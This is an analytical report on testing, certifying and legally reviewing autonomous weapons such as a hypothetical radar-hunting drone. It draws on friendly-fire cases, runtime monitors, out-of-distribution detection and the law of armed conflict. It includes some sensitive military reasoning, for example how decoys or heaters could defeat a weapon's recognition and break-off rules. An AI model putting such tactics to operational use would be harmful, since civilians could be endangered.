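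The Gettysburg's crew also relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They had little practice working with the carrier and its aircraft, because the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

The Navy later discovered that an IFF software problem behind the incident affected ships across the fleet, a real example of the shared-fault problem. An official told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, and the Navy found several of the faults during those operations.

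We can't yet learn much about automation from several other incidents in these years, because without detailed findings from investigators, nobody can responsibly count them as failures of software or of people. A German warship fired at an American Reaper drone in February 2024 and failed to bring it down. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes a US fighter lost to Kuwaiti friendly fire. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026 through what the military called "incorrect targeting".

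### The successes and how to count them

Automatic defences have also stopped attacks, and people have died when they didn't fire. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun that could have fired at the missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby. Fogarty thought the memory of the Stark had influenced the captain of the Vincennes a year later.

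In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. At that distance, there was very little time for anyone to weigh the decision. Even this narrow task can go wrong. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target. Both crew members survived.

Success rates are often disputed. The Army's Patriot project manager said the system had succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds in 1991, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it. A later GAO review found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The true rate could have been higher, because the Army had collected little data. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had refused to attach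 external ones for fear that they would shut the system down.

A similar argument concerns Iron Dome, which Israel has used against rockets since 2011. Israel reports that the system stops about 90 per cent of the rockets it engages. That figure leaves out many of the rockets fired, because the system ignores those it calculates will land on open ground. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had also challenged the Patriot claims, studied videos from 2012 and argued that the true rate was perhaps 10 per cent or less. Israeli officials and engineers rejected his estimate. The two sides disagree largely over whether an explosion in the sky shows that the interceptor destroyed the rocket's warhead.

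Even an undisputed interception rate leaves out wrong engagements, as do the success rates from Ukraine. In 2003, Patriot stopped all or nearly all of the missiles it was assigned to intercept, but it also killed three friendly airmen. The sortie count from that war only roughly indicates how many harmless aircraft Patriot correctly left alone, because many of those flights may never have come near a battery.

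### Faults that people already knew about

We can't use the four main cases to estimate an error rate for automatic weapons, since investigators examined them because something had gone badly wrong. The cases also leave out faults that testers found and fixed before a weapon entered service, so we can't use them to judge how well testing works overall. They probably understate how often people help, too, because the public may never hear about an operator who stops a Patriot from firing at a friendly aircraft.

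In three of the four cases, somebody had seen an important technical weakness before the incident. Untested conditions also help explain much of what happened at Dhahran, where the battery ran far longer than its designers had intended, and the crowded airspace around the Vincennes was unlike the open ocean.

| Case | Who had seen the weakness | What could have prevented the outcome |
|---|---|---|
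| Patriot, 1991 | The project office, in Israeli data | Telling crews to restart the system every few hours |
| Patriot, 2003 | Forces in training exercises | Repairing the IFF system, or waiting longer before firing on the Tornado |
| Vincennes, 1988 | No comparable warning in the investigation | Checking the altitude on a nearby display |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Sailors who had watched the equipment fail | Telling the people on duty, or challenging the captain |

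More trials might have exposed the Patriot's clock error years earlier. By late February 1991, though, the crew at Dhahran needed to be told how many hours the system could run before they had to restart it. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how well the responsible organisation acts when someone finds a fault.

After 2003, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, whereas Fogarty thought the captain of the Vincennes might have done better by relying on his computer. These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, while the Patriot batteries misidentified what they were tracking. Engineers can check a radar's altitude readings against aircraft whose height they know, much as they check an autopilot. Identifying an object depends far more on what else is in the sky, and the substitution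 claim would leave that decision to the machine.

A person can correct a mistaken classification only with enough time and with information from a source other than the faulty one. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute and a weak connection to the rest of the force. Investigators found that sailors in the Gettysburg incident had both the time and the information they needed, but the ship still fired twice.

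## Keeping a certificate valid after fielding

The Patriot battery at Dhahran had run far longer than its designers intended. A timer prompting the crew to restart it every eight hours would have prevented the failure.

A certificate covers one version of a weapon under stated conditions. For the radar-hunting drone, it might cover software version 3.2 over one desert area in clear daylight, with little civilian traffic and the decoys known in March. If engineers install version 3.3, or refugees start using a road through the area, the certification trials no longer support an attack. Someone or something therefore has to decide, at the time of use, whether the certificate still applies.

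This brings back part of the judgment that certification was meant to replace. An officer who checks whether traffic is still sparse has an easier job than one who approves each attack, because she doesn't have to identify the radar truck. But she still needs current facts about a particular place, and if she checks only at launch, those facts may be hours old when the drone dives. A machine can take over some of her checks:

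| Condition | What could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Software version 3.2 | The launcher, by comparing a digital fingerprint | Very little |
| Inside the approved desert area | Satellite navigation and a stored map | Jamming |
| Clear daylight | A clock and a light sensor | Dust or haze near the target |
| Sparse civilian traffic | The drone's own network, counting vehicles | The network may misidentify the vehicles it counts |
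| No new decoys | Intelligence officers | A good decoy looks like a radar truck |

### Limits on area, time and target

Armed forces can make these checks easier by restricting the weapon. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, describes the American restrictions in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He writes that American autonomous weapons attack only classes of target stored in their software and search a limited area for a limited time.

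A certificate can be easier to keep valid if the weapon operates in a stable setting. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. The conditions that mattered were unlikely to change while the mine was in place, so nobody had to keep checking them.

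Conditions change much faster on land. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A data link would have allowed a person to step in, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

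A larger search area or a longer search can make a wrong engagement more likely, even if the drone's recognition stays equally good, because the drone has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose six lorries are in the search area at launch, another six drive in every hour, and the drone has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each lorry it meets. If it finds no radar and its errors are independent, the chance of a wrong engagement is about 6 per cent after it has passed the first six lorries, 11 per cent after an hour and 21 per cent after three hours.

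A short search also keeps the commander's information fresh, whereas it can go out of date while a drone circles for three hours. Work describes a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, each of which picks a vehicle and strikes it within seconds. He considers it impractical to give every munition its own operator, and an operator could learn little in those seconds that the commander didn't already know.

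Work believes a person's decision to start an attack is enough, and that later supervision should be optional. But he also wants anyone who authorises an attack to know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. The limits on the weapon reduce how much that person has to find out, but they don't keep her information current after launch.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

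Engineers can also give the drone a detector that flags images unlike those in its training data. The detector scores each image, and the drone attacks only if the score is on the familiar side of a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass, then measure how many unfamiliar ones also pass.

In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues measured this for networks trained to recognise objects in small photographs. They tested the detectors on six sets of unfamiliar images, including textures and house numbers. For a network trained on ten kinds of object, a detector that relied on the network's highest confidence score missed 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images on average. A better detector, which combined the scores for all ten kinds, missed 33 per cent. For a network trained on 100 kinds, the two detectors missed 80 and 74 per cent.

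Other researchers have since improved on these results, but the figures illustrate the trade-off. If the drone has the 33 per cent detector and meets 900 familiar scenes and 100 unfamiliar ones, the detector will wrongly stop it in 45 of the familiar scenes and let it continue in 33 of the unfamiliar ones. Engineers can tighten the threshold to catch more unfamiliar scenes, but the drone will then abandon more lawful attacks.

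A house number looks nothing like the objects those networks had learned, so it should be easier to catch than a slightly altered lorry. A convincing decoy is even harder to catch, because the enemy built it to look familiar. The detector may also fail to flag the broken-down radar truck, since the truck looks just like the ones in the training pictures. The villagers are the reason to call off the attack, and they may take up only a few pixels at the edge of the image.

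### How a runtime monitor works

A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex system in use and stops or overrides it when it crosses set limits. The monitor can work without an explanation of the system's actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the design's three parts: a main controller, a monitor and a safe fallback.

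1. The main controller, which may be a person or a neural network, gives a command.
2. The monitor predicts whether the fallback would still keep the system safe if it had to take over.
3. If it would, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If the fallback is about to become too late, the monitor switches to it and returns control once the danger has passed.

The prediction is necessary because a system can reach a point where it can't avoid breaking a limit before it has broken it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer brake in time.

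The same reasoning can keep the drone inside its search area. Suppose it flies straight towards the boundary at 40 metres a second and can accelerate sideways at 16 metres per second squared. The radius of its tightest turn is the speed squared divided by the acceleration:

40² / 16 = 100 metres

The drone must therefore start turning at least 100 metres before the boundary. If the monitor checks its position every half second, the drone could travel another 20 metres between checks, so engineers would set the limit at 120 metres and add a margin for wind and navigation errors. They can prove this rule works without knowing anything about the network that detects radar trucks.

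The US Air Force has used such a monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and the height of the ground from a digital map. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up hard. When that path, with a safety margin, touches the ground on the map, Auto GCAS takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

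In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, at about the time of the third call.

Automatic ground collision avoidance overrides a trained pilot on the spot, and its record is impressive. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground.

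The method also works for other physical limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The monitor gradually mixed the fallback with the pilot's commands instead of switching to it suddenly. It kept the aircraft within its set g-force, altitude and geographical limits in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

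A monitor is especially useful when the main software changes often because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again after each change. If they retrain the drone's network, the calculation that keeps the drone inside its area is still valid, provided the drone flies as before. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and that a monitor adds cost and more parts that can fail or come under cyberattack.

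### Why a monitor can't recognise a civilian

The rule "do not hit the ground" is easy to write as a formula, and an aircraft can check it by comparing its measured position with a map. A rule against attacking civilians is much harder to write, because a person's status can depend on what he is doing and why, and no sensor measures that status directly. A monitor for identifying civilians would need its own recognition network, which would be about as hard to certify as the network it was checking and might make the same mistakes.

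Engineers could instead use a simpler rule, such as making the drone break off whenever a heat sensor detects a person-sized object within 50 metres of the target. The monitor wouldn't need to identify the person, and the rule would probably save the villagers with the tow rope. But most working radars have a crew nearby, so the drone would abandon most of its lawful attacks too. Once the enemy discovered the rule, it could also protect an empty radar truck with a few heaters.

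The acceptable rate of false alarms also differs. The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore had it wait until the last moment, after an alert pilot would have acted. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm does very little harm.

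A monitor meant to prevent wrong engagements should usually work more like the lift doors, because an abandoned attack is normally less serious than a mistaken one. Commanders may disagree if their drones often return without attacking. F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off or choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying. If a drone had a similar switch, the certificate would have to specify which settings it covered.

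The fallback can also be dangerous. For an F-16 about to hit a hill, pulling up is almost always the safer choice. A drone that breaks off an attack can circle for a while, but it will come down with its warhead when its battery runs out, so planners need to choose a safe place for it in advance. For a gun defending a ship against missiles, holding fire may be the most dangerous option, as it was on the Stark.

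### When the software changes

A monitor with fixed limits can't help much when the enemy changes the appearance of its vehicles. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium of lawyers and technical experts in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors on autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. To keep up, an army might have to update its software within hours.

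*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) argues that this speed is a problem for any system of testing and review. Retraining a network on recent data from the war zone makes it more useful, but even a small change to the data or training can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing can also take longer than producing the next version. If engineers finish a new version every two weeks and testing takes six weeks, version 4 is ready by the time version 1 passes. The army must then choose between the old version, which may not recognise the enemy's current disguises, and a new one that hasn't been fully tested.

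Wood and Hamilton think that cutting bureaucracy can't solve this. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where engineers could consult them throughout development. The official reviewers would see fewer surprises at the end. If reviewers first find a fault when a weapon is ready to field, the company may have to redo every later version built on the faulty one.

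This should save time when the fault is in the design. An adviser could tell the drone's engineers early that they had forgotten to specify what it should do if a civilian vehicle stopped beside the radar. She could also tell them which records the reviewers would want, so the engineers wouldn't have to reconstruct those records later.

But the adviser can't make the trials much shorter. A version still needs 299 clean trials to rule out a 1 per cent error rate, however well its engineers understand the rules. Companies would also decide when to ask for advice, so the ones that most needed it might not ask. And an adviser who has helped shape a weapon for two years may find it hard to see its faults. Wood and Hamilton's proposal avoids the worst form of this problem as long as separate officials still make the final decision, but those officials would need enough time and staff to disagree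 with the adviser.

Others would move reviews closer to the fighting. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), Michael Meier recommends letting military lawyers near the front review new and modified weapons, with help from the lawyers who now do this centrally. He doesn't think every change needs a new review. McKee and Colclough suggest headquarters could review a basic weapon and leave modifications to lawyers in the war zone. Under current Army policy, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining counts as such a change.

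A lawyer at the front can readily judge the effect of fitting a different grenade to a drone, but she can't use a description of new training pictures to judge how a retrained network will behave. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that reviewers need to foresee a weapon's effects, which is difficult when nobody can explain how the software gets from an image to an answer. The lawyer therefore depends on the test results, wherever she works.

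A weapon that kept learning during its missions would have no fixed version to certify. The authority would have to assess everything the weapon might learn before the next review, so it would need to limit what could change. For instance, it might let the drone improve its aim at moving vehicles but not change what it classifies as a radar truck.

### What testers can reuse

The directive's general duty to test changes doesn't require testers to start again every time. Suppose the enemy starts covering its radar trucks with tyres, and engineers retrain the drone's network on pictures of the disguised trucks. They haven't changed the airframe, the fuze or the monitor that keeps the drone in its area, so the evidence for those parts still holds. The testers need only check that the new network works with the old parts. For example, if the network takes half a second longer to recognise a truck,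 the drone may be too close to the ground when it decides to break off the attack.

They can also reuse recorded scenes, because the correct answer for each scene hasn't changed. Suppose the old network was wrong in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one is wrong in 70. When the testers compare the two networks scene by scene, they find that the new one corrected 45 of the old mistakes but made 15 new ones. All 15 involve lorries carrying tyres to a market, so the drone has become more dangerous to those drivers even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

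This comparison takes little human effort, since testers need to examine only the 60 scenes in which one network was right and the other wrong. It can't replace new recordings of the disguised trucks, or of harmless vehicles that resemble them. Engineers can also reuse the same scenes only so many times. If they add the 15 tyre lorries to the training data and test the network on them again, a perfect score may only show that it has learned those 15 pictures. Testers therefore need to keep some scenes away from the engineers and replace them regularly.

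The live trials are harder to reuse. The 299 clean flights are evidence about the old network, and the new one may fail where the old one didn't. If the two agree on nearly all the recorded scenes, testers could reasonably count some of the old flights as prior evidence, but they would still have to fly new trials with tyre-covered radars and with lorries carrying tyres. An opposing force should also have a chance to look for other disguises that fool the new network.

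Good records make it easier to decide which tests to repeat. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a barrister's article for arms manufacturers, recommends change logs that show what each release does and doesn't affect. This works well for ordinary software divided into separate parts. But for a drone that relies on a trained model, an entry such as "added 4,000 pictures of trucks with tyres" accurately describes the change to the training data without showing that the drone now attacks lorries carrying tyres.

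### An assurance case for the drone

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links each safety claim to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. The British safety case is one example. It helps after an update because engineers can find every claim that relied on the old version and check whether the evidence still supports it. A short one for the drone might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
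|---|---|---|
| Version 3.2 stays inside its search area | A proof of the turning rule, and flights under jamming | The drone knows its position accurately enough |
| It makes a wrong engagement in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters in its certified conditions | 299 clean trials on different days, and 10,000 recorded scenes | The trials resemble encounters in those conditions |
| It attacks only when those conditions hold (weakest link) | A light sensor, an unfamiliar-scene detector and the commander's check before launch | Traffic stays sparse and no new decoys appear before the attack |
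| The army withdraws it if serious faults appear | Recordings and incident reports | Someone finds out what each drone hit |

Together, the four claims should support a broader one, that the drone will make a wrong engagement in fewer than 1 per cent of its encounters in the war. The third claim is the weakest because it depends on facts at the time of each attack, which the trials couldn't measure. Even a small failure there matters. Suppose the drone's error rate is 0.8 per cent in the certified conditions and 20 per cent outside them, and 5 per cent of encounters fall outside. The overall rate is then:

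0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.76%

Adding the detector that stops 5 per cent of familiar scenes and two-thirds of unfamiliar ones would reduce this to about 1.05 per cent, still slightly over the limit. The army would do better to collect recent evidence on how often the drone meets unapproved conditions than to fly another 1,000 trials in the approved ones.

The written argument could still be wrong, because a drone's developers could simply assume that the drone is safe, as happened with the Nimrod. A reviewer should look for ways each assumption could fail and have the authority to suspend the certificate when one does. The incident repository proposed in Congress would help with the fourth claim.

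To strengthen the third claim, the army could have an operator look at live video just before the drone dives. She would check only whether the certified conditions still held, but if she saw the villagers, she would call off the attack. Without an operator, the army could restrict the drone to places where civilians are very unlikely to appear between launch and attack. Such places exist in deserts and at sea, but an enemy who knew about the restriction could move its radars closer to a busy road.

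## Whether the law lets testing stand in for checking the target

Under the law of armed conflict, lawyers have to decide whether an army may have the radar-hunting drone, and a commander has to decide whether she may launch it into a particular area on a particular day. Different rules govern the two decisions. Test results help with both, but they settle much more of the lawyers' decision than of the commander's.

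### Reviewing a weapon and checking a target

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct a *weapons review* of each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it requires legal reviews under Directive 3000.09. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that reviewers must be satisfied that a weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use.

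Among other things, reviewers check that the drone isn't indiscriminate by nature, which means soldiers can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. Trials provide much of the evidence. A drone that dived at lorries as readily as at radar trucks would fail the review, and 299 clean trials would be good evidence that this drone doesn't do that. Reviewers also have to decide whether the army may lawfully attack everything that fits the drone's *target profile*, the description its software searches for. The drone could correctly identify objects that fit the profile in every trial even if the reviewers were wrong about whether the army may attack them.

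Under Article 57 of the same protocol, the people who plan an attack or decide on it must take every feasible step to check that their targets are military objectives. They must also do everything feasible to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The duty to verify targets is also customary law, so it binds states outside the protocol.

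A commander can therefore use a weapon that passed its review to carry out an unlawful attack. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that engages a certain type of military vehicle. If a commander activates it where she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it too, the attack is indiscriminate. Test results help her foresee this because they show which civilian vehicles the drone confuses with radars and how it performs in dust or darkness, but they don't show which vehicles are on the road when she activates the weapon.

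### The four elements of target verification

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines what this duty requires when a machine picks the target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides target verification into four elements:

1. *Information gathering.* Someone or something observes the object and its surroundings, for example by filming a vehicle parked under netting.
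2. *Reliability assessment.* The attacker judges how far to trust that information. The film may be a day old, or the enemy may have staged the scene.
3. *Legal characterization.* The attacker decides whether the object is a military objective that the law allows an army to attack.
4. *Individuation.* The attacker confirms that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that the earlier checks concerned.

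Armies usually check a target in several stages. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff at headquarters may approve a target weeks ahead on the basis of a file. Just before the attack, someone still has to confirm that the object in front of the weapon is the one in the file. Sari argues that the legal duty to check a target is complete only at that last step.

He also argues that the duty concerns the particular object, not its class. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that the shape on a screen is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. In 2009, judges hearing the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo, similarly refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. An object's status can also change. A British military manual mentions an enemy headquarters that stops being a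 military objective once the unit moves elsewhere.

Sari concludes that a commander can't complete target verification when she activates an autonomous weapon, because the weapon hasn't yet found an object for her to check. This rules out the simplest version of the substitution claim, that a certificate and a launch order are enough to satisfy the law. But Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that requires a person to check the object, so a machine may complete the verification if it can meet the standard the law sets for people. On this account, a certificate can be evidence that the weapon is able to verify targets, but it can't replace the verification itself.

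### What tests could support in two weapons

Sari applies his elements to two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy is a loitering munition that circles over a chosen area and listens for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at any radar that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and a trained network. Pilots normally assign a particular target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous weapon of this kind that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks a chosen target until impact.

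Sari's subject is the law rather than testing, but his elements also help to show where test results would be useful:

| Element | Harpy | Camera-guided search weapon | What tests can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Receives radar signals | Films the area | How often the sensor detects a real target |
| Reliability assessment | Compares signals with its library | Scores objects against learned features | How often a match is right in the tested conditions |
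| Legal characterization | People approve a class of radars before launch | People approve several classes before launch | Whether objects that match belong to the class, but not whether the class is lawful to attack |
| Individuation | Picks one transmitter and dives | Picks one object and tracks it | How often the weapon hits the object it picked |

The Harpy's task is easier to test. It looks for the same feature that defines the approved class, a hostile radar signal, which engineers can record and replay thousands of times. It also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it has little time to lose track of the target. But if a neutral country's army uses the same model of radar, a perfect match won't show whose radar it is.

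The camera-guided weapon has to identify targets by features such as a long barrel or tracks, which some construction machinery also has. Testers can measure how often this causes mistakes, but only for the machinery they thought to include. They would also have to measure how often the weapon loses a target behind a building and switches to the vehicle next to it.

Sari is more cautious about a weapon that adjusts its own target profile, because changing what counts as a match might in effect change the legal characterization that people had approved.

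### The Red Cross position

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but it holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, it argues that commanders must, before activating the weapon, assess every strike it might make. The assessment must cover the whole search area and the entire time the weapon is active, allowing for changes the commanders could reasonably foresee.

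Such an assessment is possible only under strict limits, and the ICRC wants a treaty to impose them. The treaty would let armies use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. It would also limit the area and duration of each operation, require effective supervision and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

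Sari thinks this position leads to a conclusion that the ICRC itself rejects. If only people may make the legal assessments, and nobody can assess a truck that the drone hasn't found, then no army could lawfully use an autonomous weapon.

The ICRC's strict limits offer a partial answer. Suppose a reconnaissance flight has just shown that the search area contains three vehicles, all enemy radar trucks. The commander doesn't know which one the drone will hit, but she has checked all three. She has also come close to selecting a discrete group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US definition. A captain on the open ocean can't list the missiles that might come, but he can be confident that nothing else there will fit the target profile. Nobody could make either check for every vehicle that might arrive on a busy road in the next hour.

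The ICRC also requires a weapon's effects to be predictable. It says that using a weapon whose effects the user can't understand, predict or explain is like firing blind. Trials can show that the drone will attack about ten lorries out of every 1,000 it meets, but not which ten. The ICRC seems to want more than this. It finds it difficult to accept that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects of complex swarms, for which they would have only probabilities to go on.

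An artillery officer also relies on probabilities, since he knows how widely his shells scatter but not where each will land. However, he chooses the point they scatter around and can find out what is near it, while the drone could mistakenly strike any lorry in its search area. A smaller search area makes the two cases more alike, which is a good argument for the ICRC's limits even if one thinks its demand for explanation is too strict for a neural network.

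The ICRC calls weapons reviews essential but doesn't think they are enough by themselves. It wants a new review whenever a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how a weapon selects or engages targets.

### Whether relying on a tested weapon is enough

A commander who stays within a tested weapon's limits can argue that she has done everything feasible. Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including military ones. The states that negotiated Additional Protocol I rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly because they thought it unrealistic. A commander who makes an honest mistake after taking all feasible precautions has therefore not broken the rule.

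Several legal scholars whom Sari cites leave room for this defence. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person, rather than software, complete any step in targeting. William Boothby reads Article 57 as neutral about who or what takes the precautions. Marco Sassòli accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, provided they define the machine's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. Ford, a US Army lawyer, argues more generally in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017) that existing law is sufficient for most weapons with autonomous functions, and that their lawfulness depends on the system and how people use it.

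The defence is strongest for a commander who knows the drone's error rate, has recent information about the search area and has no more accurate way to identify the radars. If having a person check each target would cause more mistakes or let the radars escape, it is hard to see why the law should require it.

Some governments also reject a requirement for constant supervision. Turkey did so in its reservation to the UN expert group's final report, and the group's June 2026 draft stated that human judgment and control need not mean constant direct control. Neither document claims that good test results satisfy Article 57.

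The ICRC replies that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism don't by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. An attacker also can't excuse the lack of a precaution by saying her chosen weapon didn't allow it, if another available weapon would have. Sari agrees that people must take part where they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. Boothby also thinks an army should send a crewed mission if that mission can fulfil the duty and an autonomous one can't.

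The commander therefore has to compare the drone on its own with the drone under an operator, and trials of both would be evidence for or against her choice. Suppose the video link works, an operator needs 20 seconds to check the target, and the enemy needs five minutes to pack up a radar. There is ample time for the check, so the commander would struggle to justify skipping it, however well the drone did in its trials. If jamming has cut the link, she can say that the check isn't feasible, but she then has to consider whether another weapon could destroy the radar with less risk to civilians.

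An army could also make it impossible for a person to check the target by buying cheaper drones that have no link to an operator. Sari cites Kimberley Trapp's argument that states have a duty, scaled to their resources, to develop the means of gathering the information they need. On that view, a rich army would have a weaker excuse than a poor one for buying such drones.

### How much doubt the law allows

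Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, isn't contributing to military action. Sari finds that governments disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. Britain requires "substantial doubt" to stop an attack, while Norway permits one only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation.

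A test report alone can't show whether the drone meets any of these standards. Suppose trials show that it recognises 90 per cent of radar trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of lorries for radar trucks. The table shows what happens if the drone examines every vehicle once in each of two different areas.

| Vehicles in the area | Correct matches expected | False matches expected | Chance that a match is a radar truck |
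|---|---|---|---|
| 20 radar trucks and 20 lorries | 18 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 2 radar trucks and 600 lorries | 1.8 | 6 | 23% |

The drone performs equally well in both areas, but a match in the second area is probably a lorry. The drone would fail Norway's standard wherever there were more than 90 lorries for each radar truck. The commander therefore needs a recent estimate of the traffic as well as the test results.

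Some lawyers object that a machine can't feel doubt. Sari answers that software gives effect to the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence is below a threshold that a reasonable commander would accept. This is a good answer, but the right threshold may change from one attack to the next. Sari prefers the view of Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss that the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the attack and the danger of a mistake. A threshold that was reasonable in an empty desert could be too low near a village. The commander could change it before launch, but testers would need to have measured the drone's errors at each threshold.

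### Weighing the harm to civilians

Article 57 also contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits launching an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Tests can establish how close to a radar the drone usually lands and how far its warhead throws fragments. From these results, a commander might calculate that anyone within 30 metres would be in danger. But the commander can't learn from the tests how many people are within 30 metres of a radar that the drone hasn't found yet.

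The military advantage can also change while the drone is in the air. The ICRC accepts that if loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger operation against an enemy's air defences, commanders may consider that operation when they weigh each strike. Suppose bombers will cross the area at two in the morning. Destroying a radar at half past one could save their crews. At four, when the bombers have landed, destroying it may achieve much less, but a drone still circling would attack it anyway. According to an account Sari cites, the Harpy can search for two and a half hours.

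Sari concludes that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment before the weapon has selected a target. Armies could have the weapon send its information to a person who makes the assessment, though this would slow the attack. They could leave the assessment to the weapon, but Sari reports near universal agreement that current AI can't make such judgments well enough. Or they could program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

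Testers could check a rule for breaking off an attack far more easily than a machine's assessment of proportionality. They could place dummies at different distances from a radar and count how often the drone detected them. Sari expects, though, that it would be harder to avoid all damage to civilian property than to avoid harming people.

When a weapon can choose between several targets that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A weapon that always attacked its most certain match might choose a radar beside a school over an equally valuable one in a field. Testers would therefore have to check both how well the weapon recognised targets and how it ranked them.

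### What states have agreed about testing

In its draft of 18 December 2025, the UN expert group on these weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) called for "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" so that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The same list included human judgment and control as a separate item, so a government could not easily read the draft as allowing good test results to replace them.

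Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* records that a few participants in a January 2026 consultation objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, which they thought should be obligations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to carry out weapons reviews, but it doesn't specify how much testing a review needs.

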